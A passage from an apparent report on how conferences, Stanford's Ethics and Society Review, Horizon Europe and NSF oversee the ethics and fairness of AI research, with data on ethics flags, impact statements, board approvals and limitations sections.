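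Most flagged papers never reach that stage, and their authors can still submit them elsewhere. In ACL Rolling Review, authors receive reviews before deciding whether to commit a paper to a conference. In 2024, the ethics committee found serious issues in 26 or 27 papers (the ACL report gives both numbers). Authors committed seven of these to the ACL conference, which accepted three. They committed only one of the four papers that the ethics committee wanted to reject, and ACL rejected it. Authors committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues. Those who held back papers with serious issues may have abandoned them, fixed them or submitted them elsewhere unchanged.

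Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what happens to such papers. They chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree. They found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag among 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags in their data, to 1,100 in 2026.

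Of the flagged ICLR papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues looked for later public versions of these papers, which was difficult because authors often change the title, the abstract or even the list of co-authors. The researchers searched a large index of scholarly work, ranked 6,618 candidates by similarity, and kept 601 likely matches. They read each pair and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

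For each paper, the researchers found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a revision as a change to the research only if the authors had altered their procedures, such as consent or access to data, or their methods, such as the dataset, model or evaluation. If the authors had only reworded their claims or added a discussion of harms or limitations, the researchers classed the change as mainly rhetorical.

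| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83 percent of cases, the authors changed only the wording or nothing relevant. In the other 17 percent, the changes were sometimes substantial. Some authors obtained consent or went to a review board, while others removed identifying information, added safety evaluations or restricted access to their data.

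Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, nine of which involved fairness and discrimination, to find out why authors did or did not make changes. They chose the 25 to cover different outcomes, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each outcome is. Authors often replied at length to ethical criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores, and sometimes made partial concessions that did not appear in the next version of the paper. In several cases the authors treated the criticism as a disagreement about the conventions of their discipline.

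Usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. That reviewer wasn't necessarily hostile to the paper, and in at least one case gave it a 6 when the others gave it 4 or 5. Authors who want a better score next time have good reason to concentrate on the technical complaints.

The researchers also invited 25 authors to half-hour interviews, and three agreed. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers" and that the revisions largely consisted of extra tables and metrics. Another accepted that several of the concerns were fair but saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. That author's team cut the part reviewers had objected to, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the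 methods and results essentially alone, and compared review to a "coin flip". Agreement on ethics flags was indeed close to chance, with a kappa of 0.11.

### How far to trust the 83 percent

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see projects abandoned because of a flag. They confirmed later versions for only 24 percent of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and the rest could include abandoned studies, papers still under review, and papers that had changed too much for the search to match. If ethics flags led many authors to give up on harmful projects, the study would underestimate the flags' effect. The results also come from one conference. The researchers expect the same pattern at other large conferences because their review cycles are similar, though they accept that the proportions may differ. Three interviews are too few to show what researchers in general think.

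A bigger difficulty is that the study treats every flag as deserving a response, although an author who ignores a mistaken flag has done nothing wrong. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35 percent of the papers they examined together. If ICLR's flags were mistaken equally often, and if no mistaken flag led to a change, the 76 substantial changes came from about 290 papers with a possible problem. The share of papers with substantial changes would then be 26 percent instead of 17, which is still low.

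Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS often asked only for a discussion of the problem. Authors who added one would have fully met that request, although Nishi and colleagues would class the change as mainly rhetorical. Changes in wording can still matter for fairness. If the face classifier's authors already had the error rates for each group and added them to the paper, the model would be just as unfair as before, but a firm considering using it would know how the error rates differed.

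Other features of the study could make the effect of flags look larger than it is. Authors may make changes after a flag for other reasons, as the round of annotation with 5,000 people illustrates, and six of the 25 histories concerned practices that the authors already had in place. Four researchers classified the resubmissions and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but they published no measure of how often they agreed. They also did not compare responses to flags with responses to technical criticism. Perhaps authors ignore most technical criticism too once a paper has been rejected, in which case the problem lies with peer review in general.

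Even so, the study does not support the idea that a flag usually redirects research. It compared papers directly instead of asking authors what they had done, and even on generous assumptions about mistaken flags, roughly three in four authors left their methods and procedures unchanged. This is consistent with the high success rate of conditional acceptances, because in those cases the conference could still withhold final acceptance.

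### Whether a flag should follow a paper

Suppose the face classifier's authors promise a reviewer that they will report error rates by group, but the conference rejects the paper because its experiments are weak. They improve the experiments, forget the promise and submit to another conference. In the NeurIPS experiment, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13 percent chance of being flagged by the other. If the new conference behaves like a second committee, it probably won't raise the issue again.

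Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would state the category of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern, and the new conference would be free to reach its own conclusion. The disclosure would be confidential, so the technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or which conference conducted it.

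Confidentiality helps protect rejected papers from bias when they are resubmitted. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers scored a paper lower, especially on quality, if they knew that a similar conference had rejected it. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences about the effects of publishing rejected papers and their reviews, and 41 percent ranked bias against resubmissions as the most important. About 30 percent said they sometimes avoided conferences that, like ICLR, publish all submissions and their reviews.

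Conferences seem unlikely to solve the problem by copying ICLR's openness, since only 27 percent of respondents to the same survey wanted conferences to release all rejected papers. Confidential disclosure would be easier to accept, but it depends on authors' honesty, because an author who doesn't disclose a flag is unlikely to be caught unless conferences share their records.

Another weakness of the proposal is that mistaken flags would follow papers too. A team that studies bias could spend years explaining to successive conferences that a reviewer had once objected to its topic. Carrying forward only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed would be better. Conferences would then have to complete ethics reviews even for papers they were about to reject, as NeurIPS did in 2021, and ICLR would have to change its practice of giving priority to high-scoring papers.

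Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences review a study's ethics before researchers submit the full paper, while they can still change how they collect data. An early reviewer of the face classifier could have noticed how few darker-skinned women the photographs included, although there would have been no error rates to check yet. Early review would add a lot of work for volunteer reviewers, who already struggle to finish in two weeks, because they would have to assess plans for many studies that never became papers. Funders already read plans at that stage and can withhold money.

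## Conditions on research funding and the trial at Stanford

The team building the face classifier could plan to include more darker-skinned women by changing a paragraph of its grant proposal. Making the same change after downloading the pictures and training the network would take months of work. A funder can raise the problem while it is still easy to fix, and the team has good reason to listen because it needs the money.

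In 2020 a group at Stanford University tied ethics review to research funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that most AI research at Stanford never goes before the review board, but that the researchers often seek funding. The group persuaded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants to the university's own staff, to withhold the money until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

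### How the Stanford review works

Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second they state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies it. For instance, a team whose healthcare algorithm might be biased against Black patients could propose that developers audit all such algorithms for bias against underrepresented groups, and say how it will collect the data for its own audit. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

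HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. The ESR panel is made up of Stanford faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two members read each proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different background. They write comments for the researchers and privately rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most, then decides which to recommend immediately and which need a response from the researchers.

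The panel's chairs handle the rest of the exchange, partly so that panel members don't have to argue openly with their colleagues. It lasts one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, and the researchers' answers and promises become an addendum to their statement. The panel then makes its recommendation and HAI releases the grant. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

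One of the first large proposals was for AI tutors meant to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that a program rewarded for keeping students might focus on those easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked who would be in the data and whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test whether it worked for diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity throughout.

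The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to detect stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the technology to monitor staff but offered no specific protection. After a meeting with one of the chairs and two written responses, the team committed to explaining the privacy features of its design in every paper from the project. That might influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from leaving those features out.

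The team building the face classifier would have to address fairness from the start, because the ESR's instructions tell applicants to consider who is missing from their training and test data. A panel member could ask the team to add more pictures of darker-skinned women and to promise to publish error rates by group. The ESR has no fairness protocol, since no standing rule requires either step, but it can get a specific promise from a particular team because the grant is at stake.

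### The first-year evaluation

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29 percent). It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns that researchers and panel members raised about the 35 seed proposals. The most common were these:

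| Concern | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Whom the team consults and includes | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Representation in data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |

Researchers often saw that their data might be unrepresentative, but less often discussed who would suffer as a result. In 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel found at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned, which partly filled that gap. It suggested ways to reduce a risk for only six proposals and a possible collaborator for two. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding how much each problem mattered.

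The evaluators surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58 percent said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent, which is wide because so few researchers answered. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, the share across all 35 would be about 38 percent.

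The interviews suggest that "influence" often meant less than a redesign. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change, and two of these changes were significant. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question, with well-being in buildings as one application. Six other researchers were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data, so even a grant review can come too late.

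Every respondent was willing to go through the ESR again, although 37 percent of those whose proposals had passed without further exchange would do so only if they had to. This unanimity is less impressive because no respondent had lost a grant over the review. HAI had already decided that it wanted to fund all of these projects, and the ESR then supported every one.

The trial had no control group, so nobody can say how many of the teams would have made the same changes after talking to a colleague. Bernstein and colleagues also note that they didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people applied for the grants because of the ESR. The results come from one wealthy university with experts in many disciplines, and they rely on researchers' accounts of their own work. A stronger test would assign some proposals to the ESR at random and compare the resulting papers,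 datasets and models with those from the other projects. It could also send some proposals to two panels, because nobody has yet established whether different panels would raise the same concerns.

### The review since 2021

The ESR had handled more than 160 proposals by November 2024, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80 percent of HAI projects, misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. Reviewers at NeurIPS seldom flag a paper for unfairness, though they are supposed to flag only serious problems, while Stanford counts any risk that comes up. Still, far more concerns emerge when every applicant has to discuss risks than when a conference relies on reviewers to notice them.

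These later figures cover the ESR's workload and the risks it discusses, but give little evidence about whether projects became less harmful. In one case, the process went well beyond filling in a form. A team that wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals recognised that others could use its tool to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers and industry leaders, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR for more help. The ESR then began work on a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

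Stanford HAI still requires the review. Its *2026 Seed Grants* call, which offered about 25 one-year grants of up to $75,000, required applicants to include a one-page ESR statement. Checks after the award look weaker. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for yearly updates on the risks, but the 2026 call only mentions a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, due after the team has had its funding for a year. It doesn't specifically require researchers to show that they kept their promises to the panel.

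Stanford has published its forms and instructions so that other universities can copy the process, but its 2024 account of the ESR's work doesn't mention any that have. The Stanford Daily reports that some researchers have asked the ESR to look at projects outside the grant process.

### Horizon Europe

The European Union applies ethical conditions on a much larger scale through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) describes the stages. Applicants first identify ethical issues in their own proposals. Ethics experts then screen the proposals that are in line for funding, and at least four outside experts assess any with serious or complex issues. They can clear a project, attach requirements, or make the team appoint an independent adviser. They can declare a project unacceptable only after a second assessment.

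This appraisal covers fairness. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) requires applicants to say whether their AI system could discriminate against people on grounds such as sex, race or disability and, if so, to explain in detail how they will prevent it. Fernandez-Ranada's slides from March 2026 still include this question. The only AI question on the form itself, Horizon Europe's *Ethics Issues table* (2026), is a general one about human rights and values, so applicants who don't read the guide could overlook discrimination.

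According to a presentation by Karatzas (2022), scientific evaluators also assess an AI system's technical robustness, including its accuracy and reliability, and the ethics experts take their findings into account. This could help expose a weak model, though not necessarily an unfair one.

The self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so a promise to reduce bias can be legally binding, and officials can check or audit it later. This is closer to a fairness protocol than any of the conference rules described earlier. It falls short because applicants describe what they intend to do about bias, but the guide doesn't require them to report error rates for each group afterward.

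Research on the previous EU programme suggests that outside experts identify many ethical issues that applicants do not, but that most projects never face a special check. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, studied two large funding schemes from 2016 to 2019, before the AI questions existed. Of 8,482 proposals in line for funding, 4,936 received clearance with conditions. In those proposals, the experts identified more than twice as many ethical issues as the applicants had, and more than three times as many in the physical sciences and engineering. The study treats the experts' judgement as the standard, so it does not test whether they were right.

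The experts called for an ethics check during the project in 369 of the 4,936 cases, or 7.5 percent. Other teams still had to submit documents to show they had met their conditions. For the fellowships and training networks in the study, more than 99 percent of conditions fell due after the funder had signed the grant agreement. The European Research Council, which funds more ambitious projects, was much stricter, with 74 percent of its conditions due before signing. Both schemes very rarely rejected proposals on ethical grounds.

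### The National Science Foundation and British funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals on their intellectual merit and their "broader impacts", meaning their benefits to society. NSF therefore considers social effects before the work starts, but it requires applicants to explain only how their research could help people, not how it could hurt them. The ESR's creators have urged NSF to add harms to the criterion and recruit reviewers who can assess them.

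NSF has considered fairness mainly as a question of who takes part in science. One of its broader impacts goals is to expand participation by women and underrepresented groups. An applicant could meet that goal by running a summer school for girls, even if the project produced a face classifier that often fails on women. NSF normally requires annual and final reports from grantees, but these are general accounts of progress and results, unlike the EU's ethics checks.

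Only a little more than half of the NSF staff surveyed thought it was clear how to assess broader impacts, compared with 96 percent for intellectual merit, and 61 percent gave intellectual merit more weight, according to the National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF. The board's first proposal in National Science Board (2025) is to rename the broader impacts criterion "Societal Benefits". The new name would describe the criterion accurately, but it would make it harder to argue that applicants should discuss harm there.

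The ethics requirements of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council might not cover the face classifier. The council is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. It is unclear whether UKRI as a whole assesses the fairness of AI systems or checks on it after an award.

### Cuts to research on bias

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that projects whose impact was limited to "subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics" no longer matched its priorities, and it began cancelling grants the same day. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the first round at about 430 grants worth $328 million. Within about a month, NSF had cancelled roughly 1,500 grants, more than half of them meant to bring underrepresented groups into science, according to Chicago State University's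 *NSF's grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reported that the government terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants from NSF and the National Institutes of Health that year, with about $3 billion left to spend.

These totals cover every field, so they don't show how much research on unfair models was lost, but some certainly was. One of the first cancelled projects was a computer scientist's study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research*.

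The bird feeder study in that headline shows the risk of relying on funding conditions. Ashley Dayer of Virginia Tech was investigating how feeders affect wildlife and the people who watch it. Her team had tried to involve more disabled people and people of color, which fitted NSF's requirement that projects have a broad impact. NSF apparently cancelled the grant because of that work. Dayer had expected that, at worst, NSF would tell her to drop that part of the project.

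NSF still allows research on fairness. According to NSF (2025), researchers may study people by protected characteristics if this is intrinsic to the research question, fills an important gap in knowledge and isn't aimed at broadening participation in science. A project to measure a face classifier's errors by skin colour ought to qualify. A project to reduce its errors on darker-skinned women is riskier, because an official could see it as benefiting only a subgroup. Applicants can't easily tell which projects qualify, so cautious ones might leave the subject out of their proposals.

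Researchers had little protection once NSF withdrew an award. NSF refused to hear appeals, on the grounds that it was not accusing anyone of breaking the rules. A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 23 June 2025 that reinstated some awards, but by then some projects were badly delayed, and NSF was fielding questions about reinstated projects whose leaders had left their universities. More changes are likely. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NSF published a draft overhaul of its grant rules that follows several executive orders.

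A funder that can demand fairness can also use that power to stop research on it, and can do so faster than the government can rewrite the Common Rule. The ESR is safer because HAI is a university institute with its own grant programme, but it isn't fully insulated, since NSF was one of the ESR's funders.

### Research that companies pay for

Public funders have some influence over companies that want their money, and the European Commission wrote its guide partly for companies that take part in its projects. But a firm that finds the conditions inconvenient can decline the grant.

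Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies adopt an equivalent condition, such as requiring an ethics review before approving interns or permanent posts. Computing time would be an obvious choice for deep learning, since a team can't train a large model without it. Bernstein and colleagues argue that such conditions would protect companies' reputations and prepare them for future regulation. Microsoft's review programme already considered effects on communities and societies, and other firms had expressed interest in copying the ESR. A company's condition would be no more independent than its review board, because the managers who imposed it could waive it.

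### Paperwork and political control

Some researchers regard conditions as extra paperwork. An engineer who went through several rounds with the ESR called the last one "busy work" because its questions were never going to change the design and seemed much like a review board's. The complaint has some basis, since both researchers and panel members often raised matters that belonged to the review board.

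The burden on most applicants was small, though. None of the researchers interviewed wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said that a more demanding process would put them off. The panel's workload could become a bigger problem if the ESR grew to hundreds of proposals. Bernstein and colleagues think that staff or junior researchers could screen them first, halving the number that faculty read.

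The more serious objection is that a body that can withhold money for ethical reasons can steer research towards its own politics. One engineer feared that the ESR would turn grant decisions into a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. HAI's 2026 call makes that more plausible, because it lists the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria, alongside novelty and intellectual merit. Another engineer argued that research with worrying consequences may be especially important to do.

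Bernstein and colleagues reply that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for money elsewhere. That is a good answer for a $75,000 grant from one institute, but a much weaker one for a national funder. They accept that it would need rethinking if such reviews became common. They propose that panels publish the principles they apply and draw their members from across the university, which would make biased decisions easier to challenge.

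Excluding ethics from grant decisions would not stop politics from influencing them, however. NSF had no ethics panel of this kind in 2025 and cancelled the grants by changing its priorities. A right of appeal and a rule against changing a grant's conditions midway would have better protected the scientists who lost their grants.

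## What papers disclose about harms and fairness

Most readers know only what a project's authors put in the paper, even if a funder or review board has learned more. Parraga and colleagues claimed in 2022 that deep learning papers often don't discuss fairness limitations. The best evidence on this comes from content analyses, in which researchers read hundreds or thousands of papers and count what the authors mention. The earliest large analyses used the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020.

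### What authors wrote when they had to

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They first asked how many authors had effectively declined to write one. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 papers (10 percent) as opting out, some with just the words "Not applicable". They found 74 short statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opting out, so different judgments could have put the share anywhere from 7 to 11 percent.

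Authors who opted out of writing a broader impact statement mostly did so for the kinds of work where NeurIPS had said they could. About a quarter of the papers on theory and optimisation had no real statement, compared with 2 percent of those on applications.

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and half had no more than 138 words. Authors were free to write more, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, included a 4,337-word statement on misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Statements in computer vision papers, the category that would include the face classifier, averaged 166 words. Those in language papers averaged 223 words, even without GPT-3.

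Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors emphasised the positive. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", along with 1.3 meaning "strength" and 0.6 meaning "limitation". They call this a crude measure. An author who writes that a method could help doctors is describing a benefit but may not use any of the listed words.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes, stopping when further statements added little. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30 percent of statements, and authors often presented it as a good thing without explaining whom it would help. Bias or fairness appeared in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent, the environment in 10 percent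 and effects on jobs in 6 percent.

The share that disclosed a fairness limitation may be far below 24 percent, because the theme also includes authors who expected their method to reduce bias and others who used "bias" in a statistical sense unrelated to discrimination. One team did disclose a fairness limitation, explaining that genetic risk scores work better for people of European ancestry because most of the underlying studies were of such people. Another, working on removing noise from images, wrote only that failures could lead to "biases or failures" in later applications, without saying who might be harmed.

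Nanayakkara and colleagues also describe several ways authors played down harm. Some discussed only benefits, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage" by its research. Others put a brief warning at the end of a favourable account, or argued that their work only improved an existing technique and so created no new way to misuse it.

### After the statement became optional

Under the 2021 checklist, authors no longer had to discuss social impact. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact". Only 768 papers, or 32.9 percent, discussed social impact, and about one in five of these did so only in the appendix. Main-text discussions had a median length of 113 words, somewhat shorter than the year before.

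A search for set phrases can miss papers that discuss social impact in other words. Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussions, but that is a small sample. If a fifth of those 1,566 papers did discuss social impact, a random dozen would include none of them about 7 percent of the time. Even with that many missed, the true share would be about 46 percent, roughly half of what it had been under the requirement.

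They then read a random sample of 231 statements. NeurIPS had asked specifically about harm this time, but 36 percent of the statements still described benefits. Only 26 (11 percent) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five (2 percent) reported having acted to reduce one. One of the five described a more efficient method of calculation, developed to cut the energy needed for training.

Many authors attributed harm to causes outside their own work. Fourteen percent wrote about malicious users. Others warned that the model would be unfair if given biased data, or left precautions to practitioners. One team conceded that clustering methods in general had problems with fairness and privacy, but did not expect its own method to add to them. A count of papers that mention fairness would include this one, although a user could not learn from it how the method treats anyone.

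Liu and colleagues also read the 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS had made public, covering 50 papers. Reviewers asked authors to add something in 64 reviews and to remove something in only six. About half of the reviews recommended identifying or discussing a problem, and about a quarter recommended doing something to reduce it. One reviewer asked how a method performed on different people in a face dataset, not only on the whole dataset, a comparison that would expose the face classifier's errors on darker-skinned women.

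In another case, a reviewer objected to a paper's use of the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset. The authors said they had used it only because an earlier ICLR paper had, and agreed to replace it.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and accepted at least some of the advice in every reply. Authors in general are probably less cooperative, because the public reviews cover every accepted paper that had an ethics review but leave out 215 rejected ones, whose authors had less reason to cooperate.

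### Optional and compulsory pages in music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers a small field where conferences have different rules. It looked first at the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), on analysing music by computer. ISMIR gave authors an optional extra page for ethics, and 37 of its 133 papers (28 percent) used it, a share close to NeurIPS's when discussion was voluntary. The average statement had 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020.

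Eight of the 37 statements did not discuss any harm, and six of these only reported approval from a review board. Among the other 29, the most common concerns were copyright (13 papers) and musicians' jobs (8). Seven mentioned bias in general terms and five mentioned a bias towards Western music, so at most 12 of the conference's 133 papers (9 percent) raised something like a fairness limitation in their statements.

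NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires an ethics statement. Of 50 papers there that dealt with AI in 2024 and 2025, 49 had one. Most were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went far beyond funding and the recruitment of participants. Barnett and colleagues regard this as formulaic, but authors provided what the conference asked for in its guidelines, which cover funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare. The guidelines address harm to society only through a general invitation to add other relevant information.

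The third group was 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from a company. Thirteen had some kind of ethics statement. Several of the models were trained on large collections of recorded songs, but only two of the 13 statements discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging the issue. That is plausible, but the sample is too small to confirm it, and the researchers partly chose the papers themselves.

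### Reports of board approval and pay

Review board approval is easier to count than discussion of harm, because a paper either reports it or does not. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched the main archive of language-processing research for terms such as "review board" and "ethics committee". They checked 210 papers by hand and found that 94 percent had obtained approval. These papers made up less than 0.8 percent of the field's papers since 2006 and less than 1.3 percent since 2016.

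Most of the other papers probably didn't need approval, since improving a parser, for example, involves no human subjects. The lack of reported approval looks more serious in areas that produce data. Of the 42 papers in the datasets and evaluation track at the 2020 ACL conference, one reported approval.

Santy and colleagues also looked at what the boards had approved in 58 papers from conferences and journals. Nearly all the approvals were for work in which researchers dealt with people directly, such as collecting or labelling data. Seven papers had approval for copying material from websites, and only one for putting existing data to a new use. This is roughly what one would expect from the Common Rule's tests. Authors from companies reported approval in one of 841 papers.

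A fairer measure considers only papers that used crowd workers. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) did this for language processing and argued that the revised Common Rule had not anticipated online crowd work. About 10 percent of papers at three major conferences used crowd workers. Only 17 percent of those mentioned pay, and even fewer mentioned a review board, according to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023).

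Even among these papers, a missing approval is not necessarily a fault. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) used crowd workers to test ways of collecting difficult language data. Its ethics statement reports that New York University's review board confirmed such work was exempt from its oversight. In the same statement, the team disclosed that it had not dealt with bias and expected its data to "reinforce stereotypes", at least indirectly. The board had no jurisdiction over that problem.

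Hawkins and Mittelstadt searched papers from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for signs of crowd work. They read the matches and kept those that involved collecting new data from workers. For comparison, they took papers that used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, from Springer journals and from CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

| Papers using crowd workers | Board approval | Pay | Consent | Workers' demographics |
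|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 (48 papers) | 19% | 54% | 17% | 10% |
| ICLR 2021 (40) | 3% | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Springer AI journals 2021 (76) | 21% | 29% | 18% | 34% |
| CHI 2022 (66) | 42% | 74% | 41% | 62% |
| Springer psychology journals 2021 (268) | 72% | 65% | 72% | 90% |

The rate at which NeurIPS papers reported participant pay rose from 12 percent to 54 percent in a year, when the conference began using a checklist to ask authors for the hourly wage and the total spent on participants. At ICLR, which had adopted a general code of ethics instead, the rate stayed at 13 percent in 2021 and reached 21 percent in 2022, so a field-wide trend probably doesn't explain the jump at NeurIPS.

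Reports of board approval at NeurIPS barely changed, from 18 to 19 percent, although the checklist also had a question about approval. This may be because NeurIPS asked for links to approvals "if applicable", so a team that thought it needed none could skip the question, whereas every team that pays workers has a wage to report. NeurIPS did not ask who the workers were, and the share of papers that described them stayed at around a tenth.

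The numbers are small, but they suggest that asking authors a question with a definite answer can change what they disclose. A rule requiring error rates for each group would also call for a definite answer, though one harder to provide than what a team paid its workers.

The habits of a discipline seem to matter more for disclosure than the choice between conference and journal. Springer requires authors to state that a committee approved or exempted a study with human participants, yet its AI papers reported approval about as often as those at NeurIPS. Psychology papers did so far more often, partly because nearly all of their studies examined the workers' own behaviour. When Hawkins and Mittelstadt considered only studies of behaviour, 73 percent of the psychology papers reported approval, compared with 45 percent at NeurIPS, 24 percent in Springer's AI journals and none of nine at ICLR.

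### The compulsory limitations section

The language conferences EMNLP and ACL offer the clearest test of a mandate, because they made a limitations section compulsory, in 2022 and 2023 respectively, and have kept it. *What Limits Us* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) analysed 16,067 limitations sections from the two conferences between 2020 and 2025.

Before the mandate, fewer than 10 percent of papers had a limitations section. The share was 97.8 percent at EMNLP 2022, 98.9 percent at ACL 2023 and 100 percent at EMNLP 2025. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, 95 lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. The change was so large and sudden that the mandate must have caused most of it.

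The rule's effect on content is harder to determine. Thaeprasit and colleagues could not read 16,067 sections by hand, so they had a language model split each one into short passages and label every passage with a type of limitation. They drew up the initial list of types themselves and approved additions over four rounds, ending with 40. To check the labels, they coded 150 sections by hand. Their agreement with one another was 0.644 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Adding the model as another coder barely changed the figure, to 0.647, so the model disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with one another.

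The typical section is short, with a median of 138 to 150 words since 2023. The average number of types of limitation per section rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025, which leaves fewer than 50 words for each. The largest increase was in limits of scope, such as having tested only small models or only English. About 30 percent of sections mentioned these in 2020 and more than 65 percent in 2025.

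The mandate may not have caused these changes in content. At most about 260 of the sections predate the mandate, and researchers wrote those voluntarily, presumably because they had something to say. Large language models also came to dominate the field in the same years, so researchers had new limits to report, including the cost of testing the largest models. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against reading the trends as effects of the mandate.

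### How often limitations sections mention fairness

Concerns about people are a small part of what authors report. These are the relevant types, with the two most common technical ones for comparison:

| Type of limitation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of scope | 10,091 | 62.9% |
| Constraints of the method | 6,382 | 39.8% |
| Dataset bias or imbalance | 1,615 | 10.1% |
| Subjective evaluation or annotation | 840 | 5.2% |
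| Bias and fairness risks | 453 | 2.8% |
| Potential for misuse | 246 | 1.5% |
| Societal and ethical risks | 228 | 1.4% |
| Privacy and security risks | 192 | 1.2% |
| Toxicity risks | 128 | 0.8% |

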